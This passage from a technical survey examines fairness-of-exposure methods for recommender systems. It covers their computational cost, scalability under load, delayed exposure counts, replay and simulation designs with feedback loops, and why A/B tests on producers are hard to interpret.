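P-MMF treats relevance scores as given, but platforms update their models with data from the lists they have shown. In *LTP-MMF*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2023) point out that models often treat unexposed items as unwanted, which reinforces the feedback loop against small providers. LTP-MMF keeps P-MMF's prices and adds a bonus to items with uncertain relevance estimates. The bonus gives neglected items a chance to collect feedback and shrinks as their estimates become more certain.

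LTP-MMF updates its relevance model after each batch of users, so the batch size affects both fairness and accuracy. Larger batches give prices more time to adjust, but the model receives new data less often. According to the paper's formulas, quadrupling the batch size halves the limit on regret from the fairness method and roughly doubles the limit on regret from inaccurate scores, although the paper's summary of the trade-off states the reverse. FairDual (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar price calculation during training to give more weight to data from the worst-off groups.

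*FairSort* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) sets a minimum quality for each user's recommendations. When a user arrives, it calculates how much exposure each provider should have had by then, in proportion to its catalogue size or the total relevance of its items. It raises the scores of items from providers below this level and lowers the scores of other items. It then searches for the largest correction that keeps the NDCG of the user's list above the minimum, such as 0.90.

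FairSort's floor on list quality protects users from very poor lists, but the method can reduce relevance more than necessary. It rescales the corrections for each user, so they do not shrink as providers approach their fair shares, and its search still pushes the list towards the floor. A session that is almost perfectly fair may therefore lose nearly as much relevance as an unfair one. Scaling the correction by the remaining gap would avoid this.

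Wu and colleagues tested the online version on flights from the travel site Ctrip, clothing from Amazon and local businesses from Google, with ten requests per user in random order. On Ctrip, all 38,140 lists fell into the top two of nine quality bands when fair shares depended on total relevance, and into the top three when they depended on catalogue size. TFROM's lists were spread over all nine bands in both cases. The variance of providers' exposure relative to their fair shares approached zero on Ctrip and Amazon but kept growing on the Google data, where each of the 4,927 businesses is its own provider. The paper measures accumulated exposure, whose variance grows with the session even if every provider's share stays the same, so this growth does not necessarily mean that exposure became less equal.

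### What a platform must know in advance

The table lists what each method needs before the session starts.

| Method | Exposure goal | Number of users | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer program | Target shares and tolerance | Only if the tolerance narrows over time | Size of the candidate pool |
| F3R | Target shares | No | Probability of a free choice |
| FairWG | Target shares | No | Fairness weight |
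| AdaFairWG | Target shares and tolerance | No | Starting weight |
| FairCo | Merit learned from clicks, or fixed targets | No | Fairness weight, chance that users see each position |
| FairSort | Catalogue sizes or total relevance | No | Lowest acceptable NDCG |
| P-MMF | Provider weights | Yes | Fairness weight, learning rate |
| FARE | Target shares | Yes | Gain, uncertainty of each prediction |

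P-MMF and FARE do not need a traffic forecast if the horizon is a fixed number of users. If the target instead applies until a set time, such as midnight, the platform has to predict how many users will arrive by then. If it sets P-MMF's ceilings for 10,000 users and only 5,000 come, the ceilings are twice as high as they should be, and a popular provider could receive more than double its proportional share before reaching its ceiling.

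FARE has a different problem when more users arrive than expected. If the platform plans for 10,000 users, the formula divides by zero at user 10,001. From user 10,002 onwards the remaining time is negative, so the correction changes sign and lowers the scores of categories that are behind their targets. A working system would need to set a positive minimum for the remaining time or update the forecast during the day. BankFair does the latter, but it forecasts traffic for whole days.

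FairCo and the heuristics of Rio and colleagues don't use a deadline, so they avoid these errors but cannot plan for a deadline. If a group's most interested users usually arrive in the evening, a method that reacts only to past exposure may fill the group's quota in the afternoon with less interested users. None of the methods in the table predicts which users will come later. The small network of Li, Cheng and colleagues learns from a whole population beforehand, but it does not count exposure during the session, so it cannot correct an unexpected shortfall.

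Targets can change during a session too, for example when a producer buys more appearances. Suppose a group has received exactly 10% of the slots after 250 users with six slots each, and its target then rises to 20%. If the platform applies the new target to the whole session, the group is 150 appearances short. The integer program cannot make these up in the next list, so it finds no solution. FairWG and FairCo would favour the group strongly for many users in a row. If the new target applies only to the remaining users, the platform should start a new count and carry over any shortfall from the old target.

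## Response time and scalability

Response time is how long a person waits for a list after requesting it. Throughput is the number of lists a system can produce per second. One-off computation, such as training a model or calculating everyone's lists overnight, happens before the person arrives. Only response time directly affects the person waiting, but low throughput lengthens the wait when many people arrive together, and one-off computation becomes a problem if the platform has to repeat it often.

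The user waits while the system finds candidates, scores them, re-ranks them for fairness and delivers the page. A re-ranking method that takes half a second adds half a second to the time the other steps take.

Scalability is how response times change as the problem grows. The candidate pool, the catalogue, the number of producers, the number of users and the length of the list can all grow separately. A music service can add a million songs without increasing the work of a re-ranking method that always receives the 200 highest-scored ones. The number of users greatly affects a method that computes all their lists together, but the number of past users hardly affects one that keeps running totals.

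### Pool size and the exact bundle program

Rio and colleagues measured the response time of their exact method, the integer program, using the commercial solver Gurobi on ordinary Intel i7 processors. The table gives the average time per user and the gain in bundle quality over a pool of 50 items.

| Pool size | MovieLens | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 0.68 s | 1.03 s | 0.14 s |
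| 100 items | 3.39 s (+10.5%) | 12.9 s (+3.1%) | 0.46 s (+5.4%) |
| 200 items | 88.6 s (+14.0%) | 184 s (+6.2%) | 2.67 s (+9.4%) |

The heuristics F3R and FairWG took less than 0.01 seconds per user on all three datasets, even with pools of 500 items. The integer program took 184 seconds per user, so one machine could serve about 20 people an hour.

The program is slow because bundle quality depends on the compatibility of pairs of items, so the value of an item depends on what else is in the bundle. If quality were only the average relevance score, and a bundle could contain any mix of item types, the system could sort the items by score, take the best from each producer group up to its minimum, and fill the remaining places with the highest-scoring items left.

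FairWG always starts with the most relevant item, so it can miss the best bundle. Suppose a bundle has two places, item A has a relevance of 0.90, and items B and C have 0.85 each. B and C are fully compatible, with a score of 1, while A's compatibility with either is 0.2. If compatibility makes up a third of quality, B and C together score 0.90, but FairWG would choose A, which scores 0.65 with either of them.

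A method can guarantee that it has found the best bundle only by ruling out all the others. There are about 16 million ways to choose six items from 50, 1.2 billion from 100, and 82 billion from 200. A solver can discard large blocks of bundles without checking each one, but the work still grows quickly with the number of items. A greedy method that fills one place at a time makes only about 3,000 comparisons to choose six items from 500.

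Rio and colleagues point out that their problem generalises the quadratic knapsack problem, in which the value of a selection depends partly on pairs of items. That problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size. This describes the worst case, and the difficulty varies a lot in practice. With 200 items, the program took 69 times as long on Yelp as on Amazon. The Amazon bundles were probably easier because they could contain only one product of each type, which excludes many combinations.

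### Speed as part of quality

A faster method can search a larger pool in the time available, and a larger pool may contain a better bundle. On MovieLens, the quality of the integer program's bundles rose 10.5% when the pool grew from 50 to 100 items. Going from 100 to 200 items raised quality by only about 3% and made the program take 26 times as long. A platform that could wait a few seconds would therefore get most of the benefit from a pool of 100.

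The heuristics gained less from larger pools. When the pool grew from 50 to 200 items, FairWG's quality rose by 3.8% on Yelp and 2.4% on Amazon, and F3R's rose by 2.6% on MovieLens and 3.0% on Amazon. Most of these gains are smaller than their standard deviations, so they are weak evidence that a heuristic makes good use of the extra items. On Amazon, the larger pool also gave F3R more items to choose from in each producer group, which helped it reach its exposure targets.

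The integer program leads in quality when the methods use the same pool. Rio and colleagues also compared them at what they call comparable running times, giving the integer program a pool of 50 and the heuristics a pool of 500. The integer program took about a second per user, and the heuristics took at most about 0.01 seconds. The results were very close, and FairWG could do better than the integer program at high levels of fairness.

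The running times in this comparison were not really equal, since the heuristics used only about a hundredth of the time on Yelp, which makes their result more impressive. With a full second available, a platform could run FairWG many times with different starting items or fairness weights and keep the best bundle that satisfies its exposure rule. In the example with items A, B and C, starting once from each item would find the best bundle.

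Relative quality cannot be used to compare bundles from different pools, because it is measured against the best unconstrained bundle in each pool. If the best unconstrained bundle from a pool of 500 scores 10% higher than the best from a pool of 50, a fair bundle with 95% relative quality in the larger pool scores higher than one with 99% in the smaller pool.

### Large catalogues

P-MMF, the method that sets prices for exposure, avoids the problem of pairs by adding up individual scores. Xu and colleagues measured its response time on the Yelp data as the catalogue grew to 200,000 items, with the numbers of users and providers fixed. P-MMF took about 20–40 milliseconds per request on a CPU and 17–18 milliseconds on a GPU.

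Response time rose slowly because each price belongs to a provider, so a larger catalogue adds no new prices. P-MMF still adjusts every item's score and finds the highest, which probably explains the increase of 19 milliseconds on the CPU. If the increase is proportional to the catalogue, two million items would add about 190 milliseconds. A platform that passes only a few hundred candidates to P-MMF would avoid most of this increase.

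P-MMF needs relevance scores from a recommendation model such as DMF, which took about 65 milliseconds with the largest catalogue. If the two run one after the other and P-MMF's time excludes scoring, the user waits roughly 100 milliseconds in total on a CPU.

Usunier, Do and Dohmatob, in *Fast online ranking with fairness of exposure* (2022), developed an algorithm at Meta that works with many definitions of fairness. For each request, it adjusts every item's score according to past exposure, sorts the items and updates its records. The computation grows in proportion to the size of the catalogue. Sorting takes the largest share, but a recommender would probably need to sort items even without a fairness method. Usunier and colleagues conclude that the extra computation is negligible, but they do not report response times in seconds.

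The algorithm also saves memory by storing only a total for each user and each item. An exact record of how much exposure each item has received from each user would need a value for every user-item pair. In the Last.fm experiment, with 15,000 users and 15,000 items, that would be 225 million values instead of 30,000.

### Fast lists and slow convergence

An algorithm can produce each list quickly and still need to serve many users before it balances relevance and fairness well. Usunier and colleagues compared their online algorithm with a batch version that recalculates every user's list in each round. One round of the batch version takes as much computation as 15,000 single requests. The online algorithm was closer to the best solution for the first 1,000 rounds, or 15 million requests, but the batch version eventually caught up.

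This fits the theory. The online algorithm's upper bound on the remaining gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of requests, so halving the bound takes four times as many requests, while the batch version needs only twice as many rounds. The online algorithm also needs more requests when the population is larger. If the numbers of users and items grow in the same proportion, the number of requests has to grow in that proportion too to keep the bound the same.

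The early lists can be poor. With a high fairness weight, the algorithm brought exposure close to its goal within ten rounds, but in two of the three tasks users' utility was still low and took much longer to recover. Usunier and colleagues found that raising the fairness weight gradually kept utility high throughout. However, this delays the improvement in fairness, which could be a problem for a session of 500 users, since that is only a thirtieth of one round in this experiment.

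### Millions of producers

Xu and colleagues tested P-MMF's response time only with the 23 cities that serve as providers in the Yelp data. They argue that the number of providers in real recommenders is relatively small and steady. This may be true of record labels, but on a resale site or a video platform almost any user can become a provider.

Storing prices for a million providers would take only about 8 megabytes. Updating them is harder, because P-MMF recalculates every price after each user and uses a general optimisation package to keep the prices within a set of constraints. In the form the paper gives, the first constraint contains one price, the second contains two, and so on, so the total number of terms grows from 276 with 23 providers to about 500 billion with a million.

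A specialised routine could avoid most of this work. A negative price acts as a subsidy, and together the constraints limit the total subsidy, weighted by provider. When the total is too high, the routine can cut all the weighted subsidies by the same amount, stopping at zero. It can find the right amount by sorting them. The work then grows only slightly faster than the number of producers.

Even so, the system would have to process a million prices for every visitor. It could update them less often, though it might then act on old information, or it could set prices for groups of producers and check for inequality within each group. Xu and colleagues used Amazon data with 1,024 brands in other experiments, and timing P-MMF on those data would have been a useful first check.

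FARE's formula needs even less computation than P-MMF, because it only adjusts one score per exposure group and sorts the groups. Chinta and colleagues recommend it for systems where response time is critical, but they tested offline, with at most ten groups, and did not measure response time. The neural networks they trained as alternatives are small enough to run for each request, but training them takes substantial one-off computation. If each of the 100 training rounds for the evolved network tested ten variants on all 300,000 training impressions, training would require simulating 300 million impressions.

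### Lists computed in advance

A platform can avoid making people wait by calculating their lists before they arrive. FairRec, which guarantees producers a minimum exposure, works this way. Customers take turns receiving their best available product, and the worst-case computation is proportional to customers × products × list length (Biswas, Patro and colleagues, *Toward Fair Recommendation in Two-sided Platforms*, 2021).

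An extended version, FairRecPlus, also searches for rings of customers in which each person would prefer the next person's list, and then gives each person that list. But the search adds work proportional to the fourth power of the number of customers, so doubling the customers can multiply that work by 16.

For 1,000 customers, 1,000 products and lists of 20, these formulas give 20 million steps for FairRec and 20 trillion for FairRecPlus. At a billion steps per second, FairRec would take 0.02 seconds and FairRecPlus more than five hours. The formulas leave out constant factors and describe the worst case, so actual times could be very different. In one test on Google Local data, FairRecPlus raised average customer utility only from 0.9834 to 0.9841. It also reduced envy between customers, but a platform with many users would have little reason to accept so much extra computation for such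 a small gain in relevance.

*Equity by Design* compares several ways to solve the allocation for all users at once. Each pair of user and item requires a yes-or-no decision, so there are 250,000 decisions for 500 users and 500 items, and 100 million for 10,000 of each. Gurobi was efficient at moderate sizes, and methods that run on GPUs were 1.5 times as fast at larger ones. If running time grew in proportion to the number of decisions, the GPU methods could handle only 22% more users and 22% more items in the same time.

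Lists from the approximate methods also need to be checked for validity. One approach first lets the solver assign a fraction of an item to a user, which makes the problem much easier, and then rounds the fractions. In the test with 500 users, 500 items and ten-item lists, keeping each user's ten largest fractions broke no constraints. With random rounding, one of the GPU methods gave 6% of users too few items and 4% too many, and left 7% of producers below their minimum. With the ten-largest rule, the same method gave every user a full list and left about 1% of producers below their minimum.

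A second GPU method satisfied the constraints under the ten-largest rule, but its normalised utility was 0.92, compared with 0.95 for the exact solver. The paper does not claim that any of these methods is fast enough for an industrial recommender.

Calculating lists in advance suits promotional emails and notifications, which Biswas and colleagues suggest as uses for FairRec. It is less suitable for a service where users' interests change during a visit. New users have no list, and the exposure plan fails if many of the expected users don't visit.

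### Slow requests and busy servers

Average response times can hide long waits. If 99 requests take 10 milliseconds each and one takes a second, the average is about 20 milliseconds. Someone who makes 20 requests during a visit then has an 18% chance of waiting a second at least once. A test should therefore report both the average and the time within which 99% of requests finish. This matters most for exact solvers, whose running time depends on the problem. On Yelp, with a pool of 200, the integer program took 184 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 127 seconds.

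Users also wait longer when many arrive together. Suppose a server takes exactly 20 milliseconds per list, so it can produce 50 lists per second. If 25 users arrive per second at random times, standard queueing theory gives an average response time of 30 milliseconds, including the wait for earlier requests. The average rises to 110 milliseconds at 45 arrivals per second and about half a second at 49. The published time per user for P-MMF does not show how it would perform under such a load.

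Adding servers solves this problem for an ordinary recommender because each list is independent. With an exposure target, each list depends on the exposure that earlier lists have given. If the integer program finishes each list before starting the next, it can serve only about 1.5 users per second with a pool of 50 on MovieLens, however many servers the platform has. The heuristics could serve more than 100 per second when also building one list at a time.

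### Late exposure counts

A platform that needs more throughput has to run its servers in parallel, so some of them will use exposure counts that omit the latest lists. The algorithms of Xu, Usunier, Chinta and their colleagues all update their records after every user, and the published tests assume these updates are immediate.

The delay can cause large swings in exposure. In the earlier FairCo example, A and B have equal targets, A's item scores 0.05 higher, and B gets a bonus of 0.02 for each appearance by which A leads. Immediate updates keep A only two or three appearances ahead, so F is 0.996 after 500 users. If the counts refresh once every 100 users, the first 100 users all see A, the next 100 all see B, and the groups keep alternating. After 500 users, A has 300 appearances and B has 200, so F is 0.80.

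The same delay hardly matters in a long session. A is never more than 100 appearances ahead, so F is at least 0.99 after 10,000 users. A platform should therefore compare the number of users between updates with the length of the horizon, or of the window if it checks exposure over shorter periods.

A weaker correction would not solve the problem of the short session. If the bonus were 0.0002 per appearance, A's lead would have to exceed 250 appearances before B got a slot, and B would have just 100 appearances after 500 users.

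Another solution is to have each server keep its own count and aim for the full target. If every server gives B at least half of its slots, B has at least half overall, and the servers do not need to communicate. However, if each of 100 servers leaves A two or three appearances ahead, B is 100 to 150 appearances short in total, which is negligible over 100,000 users but not over 1,000. Each server also has fewer users to choose from when matching B's items to people who suit them. Assigning users to servers at random at least prevents a server from receiving only people with similar tastes.

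Hard constraints are more fragile. In the earlier example of the stepwise rule, a group with a 10% target is due 0.6 slots per list and has a surplus of 0.8, so the next list can leave it out. If 11 requests read this surplus before the system records any of their lists, all 11 can leave the group out, leaving a deficit of 5.8. The next user's list would then need seven of the group's items but has only six places, so the integer program finds no solution. At 0.68 seconds per list, about 16 requests per second keep 11 in progress at once.

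### When no list is ready

A live recommender has to show something when its fairness method finds no solution or runs out of time. It can first compute a FairWG bundle, in less than 0.01 seconds, and replace it if the integer program finishes within the time limit.

Falling back on the plain relevance ranking is riskier. If that ranking contains none of the group's items and the system uses it for 20% of requests, the group needs 12.5% of the slots in the other lists to reach a 10% target. With the stepwise rule, the system may never recover, because every fallback list without the group's items increases the group's deficit and the integer program keeps failing. A fallback that fills all six places with the group's items would reduce the deficit from 5.8 to 0.4 in one list, but that user might get a very poor bundle. Requiring one or two extra items from the group per list would spread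 the correction over several users.

Evaluators should report how often the system used its fallback during a running-time test and include those requests in the quality and exposure results. Otherwise, a strict time limit could make a method look fast and accurate because the results leave out its hardest cases.

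## Replayed logs and simulations with user feedback

Most results on exposure targets come from replay, in which researchers run a method on logged user behaviour that does not change in response to the new recommendations. On a real platform, the model learns from new clicks during a long session, users' tastes shift, and producers join or leave. Simulations include some of these changes by replacing the logged users with artificial ones.

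### Replay step by step

A typical replay test has five steps:

1. Sort the log by time and split it, for example into the first 80% and the last 20% of interactions.
2. Train the scoring model on the earlier part only.
3. Freeze the model's relevance scores.
4. Take the users from the later part in order of arrival and let the re-ranking method build a list for each.
5. Add every list to the producers' exposure counts and compare the counts with the targets at the horizon.

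Splitting the log at random instead of by time would let the model train on interactions that happened after some of those it is tested on. It could then learn, for instance, that a song becomes a hit a month later.

Exposure depends only on the lists, so counting it doesn't require click data. If a group receives 290 slots in a replay against a target of 300, the method produces that shortfall for this stream of users and these scores. Replay is a sound test of whether a rule meets its target when nothing changes in response to the lists.

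Users in a replayed log return no matter how bad their recommendations were. If scores stay fixed between visits, a user who visits five times has the same favourites each time, even though someone who has bought a game will not buy it again. A producer that joined after the train-test split has no interactions in the training data, so many models cannot recommend its items.

The log also limits the length of a session. The Steam test data for P-MMF can fill about 23 sessions of 256 users, but not one session of 10,000. Replaying the same users would lengthen the session without adding evidence about how people behave.

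### How feedback raises the cost of a target

Models often treat items that users never saw as unwanted, so a producer with little exposure looks even less popular after the next retraining.

In this invented example, producers A and B have one item each, and 10% of the users who see either item click on it. Each round has 1,000 users with one slot each, and B's target is 20% of the slots. After each round, the model averages each item's old score with its clicks divided by all 1,000 users. In round one, A appears 800 times and gets 80 clicks, while B appears 200 times and gets 20. The model therefore averages A's old score with 0.08 and B's with 0.02.

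| | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| Score of B | 0.090 | 0.055 |
| Predicted clicks if everyone sees A | 100 | 90 |
| Predicted loss from giving B 200 slots | 2 (2.0%) | 7 (7.8%) |
| Actual loss | 0 | 0 |

The loss from meeting the target seems almost four times as large in round two, although users like both items equally. A strict method would still give B its 200 slots, but the platform might decide that the loss was too large to justify the target. A method that weighs fairness against relevance might give B fewer slots, which would lower B's score further. A replay with frozen scores would show a loss of 2% in both rounds.

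The loop depends on how the model handles missing feedback. If the model divided clicks by the number of users who saw each item, both items would have an observed click rate of 0.10. B's score would rise to 0.095, and the predicted loss would fall to 1%.

### LTP-MMF

LTP-MMF, the successor to P-MMF, is meant to break this loop by giving a bonus to items of uncertain relevance. To show that the loop harms small providers, Xu and colleagues simulated 100 rounds with 512 users. In each round, the recommender optimized the trade-off between predicted relevance and the exposure of the worst-off provider, then updated its predictions from the clicks.

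The worst-off provider received less exposure when lists were short. Xu and colleagues attribute this to more items going without feedback, but short lists also have fewer slots to share. A cleaner test would train one copy of the model on complete feedback, which a simulation allows because the researchers know what users would have clicked.

In the main experiments, the BPR model, trained on the first 80% of each log, supplied the simulated users' preferences. The recommender updated its own estimates from clicks on the items it showed. The table compares LTP-MMF with P-MMF for five-item lists. The exposure ratio is the worst-off provider's exposure divided by its weight, as in the P-MMF paper.

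| Dataset | Click rate, P-MMF | Click rate, LTP-MMF | Lowest exposure ratio, P-MMF | Lowest exposure ratio, LTP-MMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.581 | 0.621 | 0.225 | 0.386 |
| Steam | 0.573 | 0.602 | 0.547 | 0.603 |
| Amazon-Beauty | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.452 | 0.468 |
| Amazon-Baby | 0.493 | 0.498 | 0.533 | 0.534 |

LTP-MMF was clearly better on Yelp and Steam but only slightly better on the Amazon data. On a weighted sum of clicks and fairness, its lead over the best competing method averaged 5.5% with five-item lists and 1.8% with 20-item lists. This fits the explanation that exploration helps most when short lists leave most items without feedback. With 20-item lists on Yelp, however, the lead came entirely from clicks, and the worst-off provider did worse than under P-MMF (a ratio of 0.327 against 0.390).

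Exploration alone did not make exposure fair. hLinUCB also favours uncertain items but ignores providers, and its lowest exposure ratio was 0.000 on all four datasets. Exploration also takes time to improve results. On Steam, LTP-MMF did relatively poorly for the first 25 rounds, then did better on both clicks and fairness than a version without the exploration bonus. A 20-round test could therefore have led to choosing the wrong method for a long session.

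The results have several limits. BPR learned the simulated users' tastes from logs, so if an earlier recommender had hidden a provider, the simulated users might undervalue it too. Users' tastes never change in the simulation, and providers never leave. Xu and colleagues studied the worst-off providers but removed those with fewer than five items, which excluded 25% of providers on Steam, 51% on Amazon-Beauty and 61% on Amazon-Baby.

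The theory is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper describes its bound on long-term regret as sub-linear, but the bound is N ln N, where N is the number of users. This grows faster than N, so it does not guarantee that the loss per user shrinks. *Bandit Max-Min Fair Allocation* (2025) proves a stronger result for the related problem of dividing items fairly while learning how much each recipient values them. Over a long series of T rounds, its algorithm's regret grows no faster than √T times a logarithmic factor, so the loss per round approaches zero. No algorithm can improve on that rate by more than the logarithmic factor.

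### New items over five stages

Simulated clicks can come from users' real choices instead of a model. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing New-item Fairness in Dynamic Recommender Systems*, trained models on half of the Steam data and divided the other half into five stages. They added new games at the start of each stage. A simulated user could respond to a game only if the recommender listed it and the real user had chosen it in the log. The chance that the user noticed a game depended on its position in the list, following the usual logarithmic weights. They used the feedback to update the model for the next stage.

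By the fifth stage, games added since the initial training made up 51% of users' real choices, but two standard models hardly recommended them. A model designed for items without a history gave them more exposure, but still far too little. The gap between recommendations and real choices grew from stage to stage for all three models.

Guo and colleagues propose a method that rewards the recommender for showing new items and for matching each user's past mix of old and new items. They report that it increased new items' exposure while keeping accuracy high. Like other tests based on logged choices, theirs probably underestimates how much users would like items they never discovered.

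### Two simulated years

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) models an artificial shop using Amazon purchase histories. The simulated customers sometimes pick from the recommended list and sometimes choose for themselves, and the recommender periodically retrains on their purchases. Recommendations made individual customers' purchases more varied but concentrated total demand on fewer products.

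In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) extended this design to two simulated years with monthly retraining. They tested eight recommendation models on data from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 Last.fm listeners. They set the adoption rate, the probability that a user picks from the 20 recommended items, to five values from 0 to 1 and ran every setting five times.

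On Amazon, the Gini index of total purchases rose from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption with the SpectralCF model. Coffee sales were 36% higher and electrical outlet sales 86% lower at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2. The simpler ItemKNN model also moved some purchases towards niche products. The effects on Last.fm were much milder. Neither study set an exposure target, but the results suggest a target for less popular producers could become harder to meet with some models than others.

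At the end of the two years, users who followed more recommendations generally had more varied consumption, especially on Last.fm. Within each run, however, individual users' consumption became less varied over time at every adoption rate. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in a final snapshot is misleading.

The decline also occurred at zero adoption, when nobody follows recommendations, so recommendations cannot be its only cause. The user model probably contributes, because 40% of the items users consider on their own are ones they have often chosen before. Comparing each run with the zero-adoption run in the same month would better measure the recommender's effect.

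### Users who leave

*Fairness Begins with State* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses KuaiSim, a simulator built from short-video data, and adds a rule that users end a visit early if they repeatedly see popular videos. The paper's method starts with a step meant to remove the influence of popularity from its estimate of a user's tastes. It then balances relevance against exposure for less popular videos.

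With the new method, simulated users stayed for an average of 26.6 steps out of a maximum of 30 in the simulation based on the KuaiRec dataset, and 24.1 in the one based on KuaiRand-Pure. The best competing methods averaged 22.0 and 17.1. The new method also had the smallest exposure gap between popular and less popular videos in both simulations. The results are averages over three random seeds.

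The simulator's design favours this method because the method subtracts a penalty for popularity from each video's score, and the simulated users leave when they see too many popular videos. Avoiding popular videos was not enough to keep users, since one variant had an exposure gap of only 0.032 but kept them for just 15.2 steps. Still, Lu and colleagues used the leaving rule throughout, and a comparison without it would show how much of the benefit depends on it.

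### Targets that change

If exposure affects who stays on a platform, the platform may need to revise its targets as well as meet them. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) propose two levels of control in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*. A fast controller adjusts individual lists to meet a given target. A slower process, working over weeks or months, chooses that target based on its long-term effects on users and creators.

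The example has 210 users with one slot each. Two groups of 100 users each prefer creator 1, and a group of ten prefers creator 2, both with a relevance of 0.9. The second large group also has some interest in creator 2 (0.4), while creator 3 appeals to almost nobody. Creators are likely to leave if they get less than 10% of the exposure. Ranking by relevance gives creator 2 only ten slots, or 4.8% of the exposure. Once creator 2 leaves, the best relevance available to the small group falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

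A guaranteed minimum for all three creators would keep creator 2 but would also give slots to creator 3. We calculate that a 15% minimum, or 32 slots each, lowers total relevance by 21%, whereas giving 32 slots only to creator 2 lowers it by 6%. De Pasquale and colleagues therefore favour a minimum that depends on relevance in this case. They add that a creator with little appeal may still deserve exposure, for instance if no other creator represents a certain viewpoint.

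De Pasquale and colleagues also argue that fairness can improve a platform's performance over time. In this example, keeping creator 2 with 32 slots helps the small group but gives a total relevance of 178 points per round, compared with 182 if that creator leaves. If the small group had 20 users, a 15% share for creator 2 would raise the total from 184 to 191.5. With 40 users, creator 2 would get 16.7% of the slots by relevance alone, so the target would have no effect. The best target therefore depends on the audience, which can change during a long session.

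### Results that follow from the assumptions

The main objection to simulations is that their results only restate their assumptions. The rule that users leave when they see popular videos is a clear example. The two studies by Barlacchi and colleagues have a subtler form of this problem. When their simulated users choose for themselves, a formula calculates each item's appeal from its popularity, the user's past choices and chance. The user's taste affects the result only through those past choices. Some of the concentration on popular items therefore comes from the formula. Differences between recommendation models are more informative, because the simulated users follow the same rules under each model.

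A simulation can still disprove a general claim. The two-item example with producers A and B shows that the loss in recommendation quality predicted for a target can rise without any change in users' tastes. De Pasquale and colleagues defend their "intentionally simple" simulations on similar grounds. Estimating the size of an effect on a real platform requires evidence about real users.

Researchers can check how much a result depends on the user model by repeating the test with other models. *SimRec* (2026) does this for a recommender whose simulated users are language models. Replacing Qwen3.6-Plus with Kimi-K2.6 raised one measure of accuracy by 0.78 percentage points but lowered two others by 1.01 and 1.66 points. GLM-5.1 improved all three. Differences of this size could reverse a close comparison between two fairness methods.

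Simulated users may all be wrong even when their results agree. *Wrong Together* (2026) points out that models may agree because they share an error, although part of that error may cancel when one group's result is subtracted from another's. By the same reasoning, a simulation may predict the difference between two methods better than it predicts user satisfaction under either one. This works only if the error affects both methods about equally. An error about little-known producers would affect a fairness method more, because that method shows them more often.

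Calibrating simulated users on logs ties them more closely to real behaviour. *Mirroring Users* (2025) trains a simulator on real user feedback. Adding its simulated interactions to a recommender's training data made the recommender more accurate. However, *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) distinguishes a simulator's usefulness from its validity, since a simulator that improves NDCG can still misrepresent real users. It recommends comparing simulated behaviour with logs and with human judgments or the effects measured in live experiments. Logs alone are a weak check for exposure targets because they contain little evidence about producers the old recommender rarely showed.

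### Random exposure

Random exposure fills part of this gap. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on the video app Kuaishou. For about two weeks, the app sometimes replaced a video in a user's list with one drawn at random from 7,583, without telling the user. The published data contain 1,186,059 of these exposures to 27,285 users, with 12 kinds of feedback, such as clicks, likes and viewing time. Two earlier datasets had only 54,000 and 4,640 ratings of random items.

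There are enough random exposures to test whether a model underrates a producer group. A group with 10% of the videos would receive about 119,000 random exposures. The platform could compare the predicted and actual click rates for these exposures and correct the simulated users if the rates differ.

Testing a complete recommender directly is much harder. If it chose one of the 7,583 videos for each random exposure, only about 156 of its choices would match the video the user saw. With a click rate of 20%, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. Researchers can get more precise estimates by fitting a click model to all the random exposures, as Chinta and colleagues did for FARE, but those estimates then depend on the model.

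The data also have gaps that no click model can fill. Gao and colleagues kept only users who had seen at least ten random videos, so the sample over-represents frequent users. Because the rest of each person's feed stayed the same, the data cannot show how tastes or visits would change after months of different recommendations.

### Choosing a design for a long session

| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
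|---|---|---|
| Replay with frozen scores | Whether a method meets its target on a given stream of users, and the predicted loss of relevance | Effects of retraining, changing tastes or departing producers |
| Held-out choices with retraining | How exposure drifts as the model learns from its own lists | Whether users would like items they never found |
| Simulated users | Which reactions could make a target fail or cost more | How strong these reactions are on a real platform |
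| Random exposure | Whether relevance scores underrate a producer group | Effects of months of changed recommendations |

The choice between replay and simulation depends on how often the platform retrains its model during the session. Suppose a platform serves 1,000 users a minute and retrains every night. A session of 500 users lasts 30 seconds, so the model's scores would usually stay fixed on the live platform too, and replay is adequate for measuring exposure. A session of ten million users lasts about a week and includes six or seven retrainings, so a replay could miss most of the rise in the predicted loss of recommendation quality.

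For longer periods, a simulation can show which facts a decision depends on. In De Pasquale and colleagues' example, a 15% share for creator 2 raises total relevance only if the small group has at least 14 users. A platform can count those users in its logs, but to find out whether creators really leave when their exposure falls below 10%, it has to observe creators at different levels of exposure.

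## Live experiments on producers

An A/B test splits people at random into two groups, gives each group a different version of a system and compares the results. The comparison is valid only if one group's version doesn't affect the other group. This is mostly true for users of a recommender, because one person's list hardly changes another's, but not for producers, who share the same users and compete for the same slots.

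### Splitting users

Suppose small producers together receive 10% of exposure under the current ranking and would receive 20% under a fair one. The platform shows the fair ranking to a random half of its users. The difference between the halves in clicks, viewing time or return visits measures the effect on users. But both halves see every small producer, so these producers all experience a mix of the two rankings and together get 15% of exposure. None can serve as a control because no producer experiences either ranking alone.

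The platform can still count the appearances and orders that come from each half of the users, but it cannot observe how producers would respond to full rollout, such as by uploading more songs, changing their prices or leaving. A seller decides whether to stay based on all its orders, from both halves.

The results for users can also be wrong if the method that controls exposure keeps a single count for both halves. To reach 20% overall while the untreated half stays at 10%, it must give small producers 30% in the treated half. The test then measures the relevance lost by adding 20 percentage points instead of 10. If users' score gaps are spread evenly from zero upwards, the recommender has to switch twice as many users, with an average gap twice as large, so the measured loss is four times the correct figure. If only a tenth of users were treated, small producers would need an impossible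 110% of the slots in the treated lists.

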